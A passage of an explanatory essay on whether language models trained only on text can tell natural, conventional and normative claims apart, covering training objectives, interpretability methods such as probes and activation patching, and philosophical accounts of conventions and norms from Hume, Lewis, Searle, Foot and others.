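# Whether language models learn from text alone to tell natural, conventional and normative claims apart

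## How a language model learns from text, and how its insides are tested

The sentences "Salt is soluble", "The euro is money", "Interrupting is rude" and "Cruelty is wrong" each consist of a subject, the verb "is", and a word that describes or classes the subject. They differ in what makes them true, if they are true. Salt dissolves in water whatever anybody thinks, so its solubility is a natural fact. The euro is money because people accept it as payment, so its status as money is a conventional fact. The last two sentences are normative claims, one of etiquette and one of morals. They concern how people ought to behave, and philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, makes such claims true.

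A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text; GPT, Claude and Llama are well-known families. In the first stage of training, the model receives only text and has no contact with the things the text describes. Researchers dispute whether it can learn from text alone what kind of reason each of the four sentences holds for. This dispute involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a model learns how people treat a claim, for example that they settle solubility in a laboratory and forgive a foreigner's bad manners sooner than a foreigner's cruelty. The second is whether it learns what makes the claim true. A model could learn in every detail how people treat claims without learning anything about what makes them true.

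### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and an illustrative model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of each token given the ones before it gives the probability of a whole passage, which is why *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) can define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

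Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and computes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p(next token | tokens so far)

The loss at that position is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 if the author wrote "all" and −ln 0.08 = 2.53 if the author wrote "that". It would be zero if the model had put all its probability on the actual next token. The program averages the loss over many positions, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average. Nobody has to mark anything in the text as right or wrong, because the next token serves as the answer.

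The "right" next token in training is therefore just the one the author wrote. Suppose that in some body of text "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continues with "visible" in 70% of cases and with the correct word, "invisible", in 30%. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. A model that assigns 0.1 to "visible" and 0.9 to "invisible" is closer to the truth but has an average loss of 1.64. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so training pushes the second model towards the popular error. The formula also treats "soluble", "money", "rude" and "wrong" alike, as tokens that did or did not come next.

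Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that clean text would not entirely cure this. They use the model as a classifier, counting a string as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability, and show that the model's rate of writing errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. When facts follow no pattern, the classifier has little basis for telling valid strings from invalid ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the text is correct. Solubility and table manners follow far more of a pattern than birthdays do, so this bound matters less for the four sentences above. But it does illustrate that the training objective is to fit the distribution of text, and that truth affects the model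 only through that text.

### When tracking the truth lowers the loss

A page that contains one falsehood may be more likely to contain another, and a model that detects the first can better predict the second. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this clustering in news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If falsehoods were distributed at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The observed rate was 0.09%, about double. This is weak evidence, partly because an article may mention an event in order to deny it.

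Their stronger argument comes from an artificial world. Each training example names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, such as "Paris" for the capital of France and "British" for Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both attributes are correct; otherwise the generator draws both at random. A model that works out from the first attribute whether the example is a truthful one can predict the second attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, the saving on that prediction is

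H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits,

which is a full bit when half the examples are truthful and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on such data memorised the attributes first and only later developed an internal signal that separates truthful from untruthful examples. So the pressure exists, and networks respond to it. What they respond to, however, is a thin sort of truth: in this world the "true" attribute is by construction the one that appears most often with its subject.

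*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, tests what networks learn when truth and error are equally frequent. Krestnikov trained networks from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A network that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main networks, with 86 million parameters, modestly favored the correct solution, scoring 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference. When the errors all followed one systematic false rule, networks of every size scored below 50%, from 43.5 to 48.8%, which Krestnikov attributes to the false solutions being slightly shorter.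 With a false rule of a different construction, which corrupted only the first multiplication, the 86-million-parameter network favored the correct solution, scoring 55.6%, but he has no explanation backed by measurements.

These networks mostly failed to favour a correct rule over a consistent false one. This matters for conventions because a well-kept convention is also a rule that a community applies consistently. The result may not carry over from networks with 86 million parameters to large models. If it does, a model cannot learn from consistency alone that "Salt is soluble" and "The euro is money" hold for different reasons. It would have to learn this from the text around such sentences.

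### Base models and post-training

This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has gone through only this stage is a base model. The chat assistants that most people use have also had post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two steps. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model with the same loss on questions and requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually compare two responses to the same request and mark one as accepted and the other as rejected, and an algorithm then makes responses like the accepted one more probable. Their example is a normative one, in which a user asks for help with embezzling money. The accepted response declines because embezzling is a felony, and the rejected one starts to explain how to fake expense reports.

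An assistant that condemns embezzlement may therefore have learned to do so from the people who rated its answers. The base model is better evidence of what text alone can teach, but it is imperfect evidence. Developers filter web text for quality and offensive content before training, so someone's idea of acceptable language has already shaped what the base model learns from. According to Jurafsky and Martin, models trained on text without toxic language write somewhat less of it and are also worse at detecting it.

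A base model does not reliably answer questions, because a question in its training text may be followed by another question rather than an answer. Researchers instead give it the words "Interrupting is" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "rude" and "wrong" as the next word. They also put a few worked examples before the test sentence, which makes an answer of the same type a more likely continuation.

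The result of a test can depend on which saved version, or checkpoint, of a model is used. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, through successive checkpoints. One of its tests shows the model three sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and then a sum whose answer is 8. A model that only continues the pattern will answer 4. OLMo3 with 32 billion parameters gave the correct answer in 81% of cases after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, in none after 2.19 trillion, and in 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Another test checks whether the model's answers follow what is true or what merely sounds true. Its worked examples are plainly true or plainly false ("The Renaissance began in Japan"), while the test items are common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than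 its year. The same model's results on this test also moved back and forth between checkpoints, although its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. Researchers should probably test more than one checkpoint before reporting that a base model does or does not draw some fine distinction.

### Inside the network

Besides studying a model's answers, researchers can examine what it computes if its parameters are public. Two prompts help explain the tools for doing this. After "Interrupting a guest is", a model might put a high probability on "rude", and after "Welcoming a guest is", it might prefer "polite". These prompts are a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one word, so any difference in the response must start from that word.

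Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in another chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer is a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), and every layer adds something to that vector. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. The model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state after the last layer, so in the example any information that favours "rude" must have reached the vector for "is", the last token.

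The word "is" on its own contains no information about interrupting. Attention heads bring that information over from earlier tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the token's hidden state. A head at "is" might give most of its weight to "Interrupting". Each layer has many heads in parallel, each with its own parameters. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, has 512 heads in total.

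A direction is a vector, in the same space as the hidden states, that researchers take to stand for one property. To find a direction for disapproval, one could subtract the hidden state at "is" in "Welcoming a guest is" from the one in "Interrupting a guest is", do the same for many other pairs, and average the differences. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) built directions this way to separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. To compare a new pair of sentences, they took the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with the direction and checked which was larger.

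A direction used like this is a simple probe. More often, a probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states with known labels. The researcher might collect the hidden states of several hundred sentences, label each as etiquette or morals, train the classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest. If it correctly labels "Interrupting a guest is", which was not in its training data, the hidden state contains something that correlates with the label.

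Activation patching tests a component of a model by replacing its output with the output it gave for a different prompt. For example, a researcher runs "Interrupting a guest is" through the model again, but replaces one head's output with what that head produced for "Welcoming a guest is". If "rude" becomes less likely and "polite" more likely, that head carries part of the difference between the prompts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested every head of 14 models this way, one at a time. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponded to a position in the other. They measured a head's effect as the change in the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving words.

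Steering is a similar test that uses a direction. The researcher adds the disapproval direction to the hidden state at "is" in "Welcoming a guest is" and checks whether the model becomes more likely to continue with "rude". Researchers can also remove a direction, or replace an attention head's output with its average over many prompts, to see which abilities the model loses.

The last tool, the sparse autoencoder, is used when researchers have no particular property in mind beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large set it has learned. These vectors are called features, and researchers try to work out what each one responds to. In "Interrupting a guest is", one feature might respond to social occasions and another to the verb. But the reconstruction loses information. Liga and colleagues measured how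 much of the difference between the two versions of a pair it keeps, on a scale where 1 means all of it, and found a median of 0.04 across 14 autoencoders.

### Three levels of evidence

Saying that a model "distinguishes" etiquette from morals can mean three things, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the model's answers sort the claims correctly by kind. The second is that researchers can tell which kind a claim is from the model's hidden states. The strongest is that the model uses that information to produce its answers.

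A language model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but they may not show a distinction that its hidden states contain. Sentence probabilities depend on much besides the property of interest, such as how common the words are. Lepori and colleagues fitted two statistical models to people's judgments of what is possible. One used sentence probabilities from Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, and the other used its hidden states along the directions they had identified. The version with sentence probabilities gave a 0.57 chance that people would call cleaning a cloud possible, only slightly below the 0.62 for cleaning a road. The version with hidden states gave 0.09 for the cloud and 0.94 for the road. Among the human participants, 5% called cleaning a cloud possible and 97% called cleaning a road possible.

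A distinction that researchers can read from a hidden state may not affect the model's answer. In Liga and colleagues' study, a classifier used the output of ten heads to tell whether a prompt concerned morals, prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. Patching had identified these heads as important for moral answers. The classifier was right in 83% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing, but the same kind of classifier also reached 83% on ten heads chosen at random. The information was spread widely through the network, and finding it in the important heads did not show what those heads do with it.

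To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene by patching, removing or adding it, and see whether the answer changes as expected. Stricter criteria include further requirements, such as leaving unrelated answers unchanged. This kind of evidence is scarcer. Lepori and colleagues steered models along the directions that separate possible from impossible events, but they describe the results as preliminary.

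A probe trained to read the status of a claim from a model's hidden states may pick up something else, such as vocabulary. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 200 sentences about etiquette and 200 about morals. The etiquette sentences mention guests, forks and thank-you notes, and the moral ones mention thefts, lies and injuries. A probe that has learned only the vocabulary of dinner parties will sort them almost perfectly, but it will also label the unfinished moral claim "Poisoning a guest is" as etiquette.

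This happens in practice, and not only with probes. Liga and colleagues searched for autoencoder features that respond to moral prompts but not to neutral ones, and found 91 in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The moral prompts all ended in "is morally", and the neutral ones ended in phrases like "is typically". The features' average activation was 0.150 on the moral prompts and 0.001 on the neutral ones. Swapping the endings showed that the features were responding to the word "morally" rather than to moral content. Their average activation rose to 0.096 on neutral prompts, about things like the weather, that now ended in "morally", and fell to 0.007 on moral prompts that now ended in "typically".

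A test can control for vocabulary by keeping the words the same while the property changes. This is sometimes easy for events. Lepori and colleagues tested their directions on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words in a different order. It is rarely possible for manners and morals, because turning a breach of etiquette into a moral wrong usually requires different words. Liga and colleagues therefore used a weaker control. They wrote moral and non-moral pairs from the same sentence templates, with edits of the same size in the same place, and showed each pair to the models with and without the word "morally". They kept only the pairs that at least four of five annotators, who did not know the intended labels, classified the same way.

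## Natural, conventional and normative claims told apart

Annotators need some idea of what separates moral sentences from non-moral ones to sort them. Most of the many distinctions philosophers have drawn here come down to two questions about a claim. The ought question is whether the claim concerns what ought to be done or believed, or what is good, right or justified. The acceptance question is whether the claim holds because people accept it.

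If the answer to both the ought question and the acceptance question is no, the claim, if true, states a natural fact. If only the answer to the acceptance question is yes, it states a conventional fact. If the answer to the ought question is yes, the claim is normative, whatever the answer to the acceptance question. People easily confuse the two questions because many of the rules they live by, such as table manners, are normative and also exist because people accept them.

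### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The classic text on the ought question is Book III, Part I of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Hume complains that writers on morals begin with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then slip into statements that all contain "ought" or "ought not". The change is easy to miss, but he thinks "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer owes the reader a reason why it should follow from statements of an entirely different sort. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, counts this passage among the book's most discussed paragraphs. It is famously summarized as the claim that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is".

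For example, "Beating a dog causes it pain" does not entail "Beating a dog is wrong". The inference needs another premise, such as "Causing pain for no good reason is wrong", which is also normative. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that compound sentences cause some trouble for the rule. "Salt is soluble" entails "Either salt is soluble or cruelty is wrong", because an "or" sentence is true whenever either half is true. It is hard to say whether that compound is a normative claim, so the ought question works best on simple claims.

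Hume also defended a much bolder thesis, that moral claims rest on our feelings rather than on facts about the act. He asks the reader to look for the vice in a wilful murder. The reader will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but no vice until he notices his own disapproval. Hume also denies that vice consists in a relation between the things involved. A sapling that outgrows and destroys its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. An opponent will say that the child wills the killing and the sapling does not. Hume answers that the will is only the cause of the killing and doesn't change the relation. But the opponent can insist that the relation that matters is the one between a will and its victim. Hume found it hard to imagine a relation that holds only between a mind's acts and outside objects, but this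 only challenges the opponent to describe one and doesn't prove that none exists.

A reader can consistently accept the rule about deduction and reject the bolder thesis, holding both that every argument for an "ought" needs an "ought" among its premises and that cruelty would be wrong even if nobody disapproved of it.

### Lewis on conventions

To answer the acceptance question, we need to know what counts as accepting something. Hardly anyone who uses money or speaks English ever agreed to do so. Language could not have begun with an agreement, since the parties would have needed a language to make it in. In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis set out to explain how conventions can exist without anyone ever having agreed on them.

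His explanation starts from coordination problems, such as two cars approaching each other on a narrow road. Suppose each driver gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and 0 otherwise. This gives two equilibria, combinations in which neither driver could do better by changing alone. Nothing about roads or cars favours one over the other. Drivers keep right because they expect others to, and they expect this because others have kept right in the past.

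The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes the fuller definition that Lewis built on this. It concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population P in a recurrent situation S. Let R be driving on the right, P the drivers of the United States, and S the meeting of cars on a two-lane road. R is a convention if and only if the following five things are true, and are common knowledge among the drivers:

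1. Everyone drives on the right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to drive on the right.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone drive on the right, on condition that at least all but one do.
5. There is an alternative, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R (driving on the left), and everyone would prefer that everyone follow it, on condition that at least all but one did.

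Common knowledge means, roughly, that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow for occasional exceptions.

Lewis's fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Eating is not a convention, even though everybody does it, because no alternative would serve as well. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also work, as it did in Sweden until 1967. Lewis says that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, even though American police fine people for it. Similarly, he holds that a shopkeeper takes coins because other people will take them in turn, and that the law on legal tender makes little difference.

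A claim is conventional only if people's acceptance makes it true. It is not enough for acceptance to have caused the situation the claim describes. American cars have the steering wheel on the left because Americans drive on the right. But the position of the wheel in a given car is a natural fact, and would stay the same if everyone changed their mind about it overnight.

Critics have disputed nearly every part of the definition. Margaret Gilbert described a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes, although few members still send any. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, by dividing labour with themselves over time. Lewis had mentioned such a case, but seems to have thought it unusual and not literally a convention. Others, including Cailin O'Connor, think that being conventional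 is a matter of degree. Defining a conventional fact more loosely, as one that holds because a group accepts or practises it, avoids the dispute over Gilbert's example.

Tyler Burge's objection matters more for language models. He imagines an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. Burge argues that their language is still a convention, because it arose through historical accident and they could have learned another with about the same effort. If he is right, people can be wrong about the status of their own conventions. A model trained only on this society's writings could learn perfectly how its members treat their words, but it would also learn their belief that the words are not conventional.

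### Searle on institutional facts

Lewis's definition fits driving well but explains little about how a piece of paper becomes a banknote. The most useful account of that is in John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Searle separates brute facts, which need no human institution to exist, from institutional facts, which do. In an example from Barry Smith's *The Ontology of Social Reality* (2003), Earth's existence is a brute fact and Utah's is an institutional one.

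Searle argues that people create institutional facts by accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Bills that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). Smit and Buekens (2023) give the example of a line that counts as the goal line during a football match, and they stress that Searle requires the recognition to be collective. Searle calls such rules constitutive because they make a new activity possible. The rules of chess are constitutive because chess could not be played without them. "Drive on the right" is a regulative rule because people could drive before the rule existed.

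Searle distinguishes the rules of chess from its conventions, because "convention" suggests something arbitrary. In his usage, it is a rule that checkmate wins the game and a convention that the king is taller than a pawn. This distinction does not affect the acceptance question. Bishops move diagonally because players accept a rule to that effect, so the claim that they do states a conventional fact.

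People can be wrong about conventional facts. Someone who thinks a genuine five-dollar bill is worth fifty dollars is mistaken. People accept a general rule, and that rule determines the particular cases, even when everyone believes otherwise. For example, a forged note is not money even if it fools every shopkeeper in town.

Searle also addresses a puzzle about acceptance itself. An object is a screwdriver only because people use it or regard it as one. But that people regard it as a screwdriver is a fact about their minds, and it does not depend on whether anyone else thinks they do. "Most shopkeepers trust the euro" is therefore a natural claim about shopkeepers, although their trust is part of what makes the euro money.

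### The two questions applied

The table gives the answers for eleven claims and shows whether each claim is contingent (true, but it could have been otherwise) or necessary.

| Claim | Concerns what ought to be, or what is good? | Holds because people accept it? | Contingent or necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 °C at sea level | No | No | Contingent |
| Seven is a prime number | No | No | Necessary |
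| All bachelors are unmarried | No | No (acceptance only gives the words their meaning) | Necessary |
| This note is worth ten euros | No | Yes | Contingent |
| Bishops move diagonally | No | Yes | Contingent |
| In that house, shoes come off indoors | No | Yes | Contingent |
| Theft is illegal in France | No | Yes | Contingent |
| In France you ought to drive on the right | Yes | Partly | Contingent |
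| You should answer a third-person invitation in the third person | Yes | Yes | Contingent |
| You ought not to believe a contradiction | Yes | Disputed, but mostly no | Necessary, if true |
| Cruelty is wrong | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Some of these answers need defending. The number in the first row depends on the Celsius scale, which people invented. Searle answers a similar worry about miles by saying that we need the institution of measuring to state a distance, but the distance exists without it. The same is true of the boiling point. Lewis likewise thinks that language rests on convention, but that convention only settles which words state a necessary truth and does not create the truth. Logical positivists such as Rudolf Carnap disagreed, and would have answered "Yes" in the row about bachelors. Their view has fewer supporters today, largely because of W. V. Quine's objections.

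The "natural" facts in this table include truths of arithmetic, which is a wider use of the word than usual. Natural facts can be contingent or necessary, and scientists may have to discover even the necessary ones. For example, scientists discovered that water is H₂O, and many philosophers follow Saul Kripke in holding that it could not have been anything else. Conventional facts are contingent, since a convention in Lewis's sense always has an alternative. Players who have agreed to play chess have no choice about how bishops move, but people could have played a different game.

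The row about driving in France is marked "partly" because acceptance explains why the right is the side to drive on, but does not obviously explain why anyone ought to conform. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because if I know that others expect and prefer me to conform, and I prefer it too, then other things being equal I ought to. Gilbert answered that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could follow one of Lewis's conventions without regarding it as a norm. For driving, we can add the premise that one ought not to endanger others, and few people would say that this premise holds only because a group accepts it.

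Philosophers disagree most about the last row. The rationalists whom Hume attacked thought that right and wrong consist in eternal "fitnesses" of things, the same for every rational being. They would answer no to the acceptance question and call the claim necessary. Hume thought that "Cruelty is wrong" depends on a feeling that human nature produces in us, and he compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds. On his view, the wrongness of cruelty depends on people but not on their accepting a rule, so they could not abolish it by agreement. But he thought that justice, promise-keeping and good manners were human inventions, so he would fill in the row differently for "Theft is wrong". Gilbert Harman held that all moral truths result from social convention and hold only relative to a society's conventions, so he would answer yes to the acceptance question. Other philosophers deny that any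 moral claims are true.

These philosophers can all agree on the ought question, so a researcher who uses only that question to label test sentences as normative does not have to take sides among them. Labelling moral sentences as "true whatever people accept", however, assumes that Harman is wrong. It is also hard to say which normative claims are moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, decades of work by eminent philosophers produced nothing close to an agreed definition. The same entry warns against confusing "moral as opposed to non-moral" with "moral as opposed to immoral". "Cruelty is admirable" is a moral judgment in the first sense, even though it is a bad one. The psychologist Elliot Turiel, whose tests researchers later adapted for language models, classified judgments by whether people apply them everywhere and regardless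 of what authorities say. These criteria describe how people treat a rule but do not establish what makes it binding.

### Reporting a norm and endorsing it

The table lists "In that house, shoes come off indoors" as a conventional fact, although it is about a norm. The sentence is a norm report, which means it states that a norm is in force somewhere. A visitor who finds the custom absurd can still say it truthfully.

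The difficulty is that people often use the same words to report a norm and to endorse it. The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright, in *Norms, Language and Truth*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), separates the norm from the norm-formulation, which is the sign or the words that express it. A formulation need not contain any words, and his example is a traffic light. One formulation can also serve several purposes. Take "You must not park here":

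- A landowner who says it to a driver on her land may be making a rule. Before she spoke, there was no prohibition.
- A passer-by who says it to a tourist who has missed the sign is making a norm report. The report is true if the town's regulations forbid parking there.
- A neighbour who says it because ambulances need the space is making a normative claim, and would stand by it if the town took the sign down.

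*Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* explains the first two cases as two kinds of utterance with the same content. A normative utterance makes its content true in the right circumstances. An assertive utterance is true or false depending on the system of norms it refers to. The neighbour's case needs separate treatment because she neither creates a rule nor relies on an existing one.

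One way to tell a report from an endorsement is to add "but there's nothing wrong with it, and I would". The passer-by can add this without contradicting himself, but the neighbour would be taking back what she had said.

Von Wright's list of the parts of a prescription helps explain why the words are ambiguous. In *The Analysis of Norms*, another chapter of the same book, he names six: the norm's character, its content, its condition of application, the authority who issues it, the subjects it is addressed to, and the occasion. "You must not park here" gives the character (a prohibition), the content (parking), the subject and the place, but not the authority. Adding "according to the town council" removes most of the ambiguity, but people seldom do this in ordinary talk.

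In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same difference as one between internal and external points of view. People who take the internal point of view accept a rule and use it as a standard for their own conduct and that of others. An observer who takes the external point of view does not accept the rule. The most detached observer would record only that cars usually stop when the light turns red, much as one might record that clouds usually come before rain. But an observer can also report, as an anthropologist does when describing a norm, that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, without treating it as a reason herself.

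A base model might give "rude" a high probability after "Interrupting a guest is", but either a sociologist describing dinner parties or a parent scolding a child could use the word there. Because of this ambiguity, the high probability does not show which use the model has learned, or whether it distinguishes the two.

### A rule in force and a reason to act

A norm can apply to a person without giving that person any reason to obey it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot made this point in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Her title refers to Immanuel Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative depends on what someone wants. For example, the advice to warm the jug applies only if you want your coffee hot. A categorical imperative binds people whatever they want, and Kant thought that moral requirements were categorical.

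Foot observed that the "should" of etiquette does not lapse either. By its rules, a guest should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if the guest does not care about etiquette or has good reasons to ignore what Foot calls "this piece of nonsense". Club rules work the same way. A club secretary who tells a member what he should not do in the smoking room need not take it back after learning that the member is resigning tomorrow.

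The requirements of etiquette apply to people regardless of their wishes, yet nobody believes they are categorical imperatives. On the usual view, they do not in themselves give anyone a reason to act, whereas moral considerations give reasons "to any man", as Foot puts it. She could not find a good argument for this supposed difference, and concluded that moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than judgments of etiquette do. In her view, a person who does not care about others may act wrongly without acting irrationally. This position, which Foot later gave up, did not deny that moral judgments can be true.

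Even those who reject her conclusion can use the distinction. "You should answer in the third person" can mean that the rule of etiquette requires it, which is close to a norm report. It can also mean that the guest has a reason to answer that way, which is normative in a fuller sense. A model might handle the first meaning flawlessly, listing every requirement of etiquette and morals with its scope and exceptions, without representing that anyone has a reason to comply with any of them.

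### Hard cases

The best-known attempt to deduce an "ought" from an "is" uses a conventional fact as its bridge. Searle published it in 1964, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
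5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

The derivation assumes normal circumstances, for example that Jones was not acting in a play and that Smith has not released him. Step 1 is a plain fact about sounds. The move to step 2 relies on the constitutive rule that uttering such words counts as promising. Searle argued that step 3 follows because to promise is to undertake an obligation.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, objected that this rule is not a neutral fact about words. He argued that anyone who accepts that saying "I promise" really puts people under obligations has already accepted a moral principle, and that Searle needs this principle to reach his conclusion. If step 5 means only that the institution of promising requires Jones to pay, it follows from the earlier steps, but it is a norm report. If it endorses the norm and means that Jones has a reason to pay, the argument is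 missing a premise. The code of duelling also had constitutive rules, under which a gentleman who received a proper challenge was obliged to fight. From the fact that a man received one, we can conclude that the code required him to fight, but few people would conclude that he ought to have fought.

Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, defend the *Speech Acts* version of Searle's argument against its reputation as a disaster. They read it as an account on which people in a sense construct norms, but norms are still real and part of the natural world. That may be right about obligations inside an institution, but it does not help with the duellist, whose obligation was as real inside his institution as Jones's is inside his.

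Words such as "cruel" are also difficult because they both describe someone, as willing to cause suffering or indifferent to it, and condemn him. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick", in contrast to thin ones such as "wrong". Some philosophers think the description and the condemnation can be separated, so that "cruel" means something like "causes needless suffering, and is bad for that reason". Others think nobody could learn which actions to call cruel without understanding the point of condemning them. Searle found such vocabulary hard to avoid. When he described ordering a beer in a Paris café as neutrally as he could, even his nouns implied standards, since a waiter can be rude or polite and a beer can be flat.

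"Interrupting is rude" combines all three kinds of claim. It involves the natural claim that interrupting stops someone from finishing a sentence, the conventional claim that this counts as disrespect at this dinner table, and the normative claim that one ought not to show disrespect to a guest. The conventional claim fits Searle's formula exactly, and in some circles people take interruptions as a sign of interest instead. The sentence therefore does not belong in a single row of the table. "Cruelty is wrong" is a flawed test sentence for a different reason. If "cruel" already contains the condemnation, a model could complete the sentence correctly from the meaning of the word alone. "Hurting a cat for fun is wrong" is a better test.

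Even biological terms can combine description and evaluation. Doctors speak of a malfunctioning heart, which suggests that hearts are supposed to do something. Larry Wright proposed defining functions by causes alone: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. "The heart's function is to pump blood" would then state a natural fact. Searle objected that colds spread germs, and would not exist if they didn't, yet nobody says that colds are for spreading germs. In his view, we call pumping the heart's function only because we value survival.

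"Murder is illegal" is a norm report when it describes a country's law, although it looks normative because people condemn murder. It is true because legislators and courts accept certain rules, and a person could assert it without thinking murder wrong. In legal usage, however, "murder" means a kind of unlawful killing, so in that sense the claim is true by definition, like the one about bachelors. "Poisoning a business rival is illegal" avoids this problem because its truth depends on what the legislature has done. "Poisoning a business rival is wrong" can be true even in a country with no law against it.

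Some normative claims are about good reasoning rather than morals or manners. "Salt is soluble" and "Salt is not soluble" cannot both be true, which is a natural and necessary fact. That you ought not to believe both is a further, normative claim. Some standards of reasoning do rest on acceptance. Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, and they could have settled on 4% or 1%. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its account of Quine's objections to Carnap, people can agree to follow a rule of inference without ensuring that the rule leads from truths to truths. If villagers agreed to infer from a wet street that it had rained, they would still be wrong whenever the street was wet only because somebody had washed it.

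## The argument that text cannot teach the difference

Someone who knew those villagers only from their diaries would read again and again that the street was wet and so it had rained. The diaries might never reveal that the rule is unreliable. According to one argument, a language model is in a similar position with regard to the status of every claim it reads:

1. The training of a base model depends only on which strings occur in the training text and how often.
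2. People assert natural, conventional and normative claims in the same grammatical form.
3. How often people write a claim reflects what they say, and not why the claim holds.
4. So situations that differ in the status of a claim could produce the same text.
5. So a model that learns only from text cannot learn the status of claims.

Support for these steps comes from a thought experiment about an octopus, a theorem about programming languages, and psychological work on how people think about categories such as dogs and cars. None of it was about whether claims are natural, conventional or normative, so it needs some adapting.

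### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and its communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to get across. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent is about a real window.

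In their story, two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B replied that way to similar messages. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. It has never seen a rope, a coconut or a bear, and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

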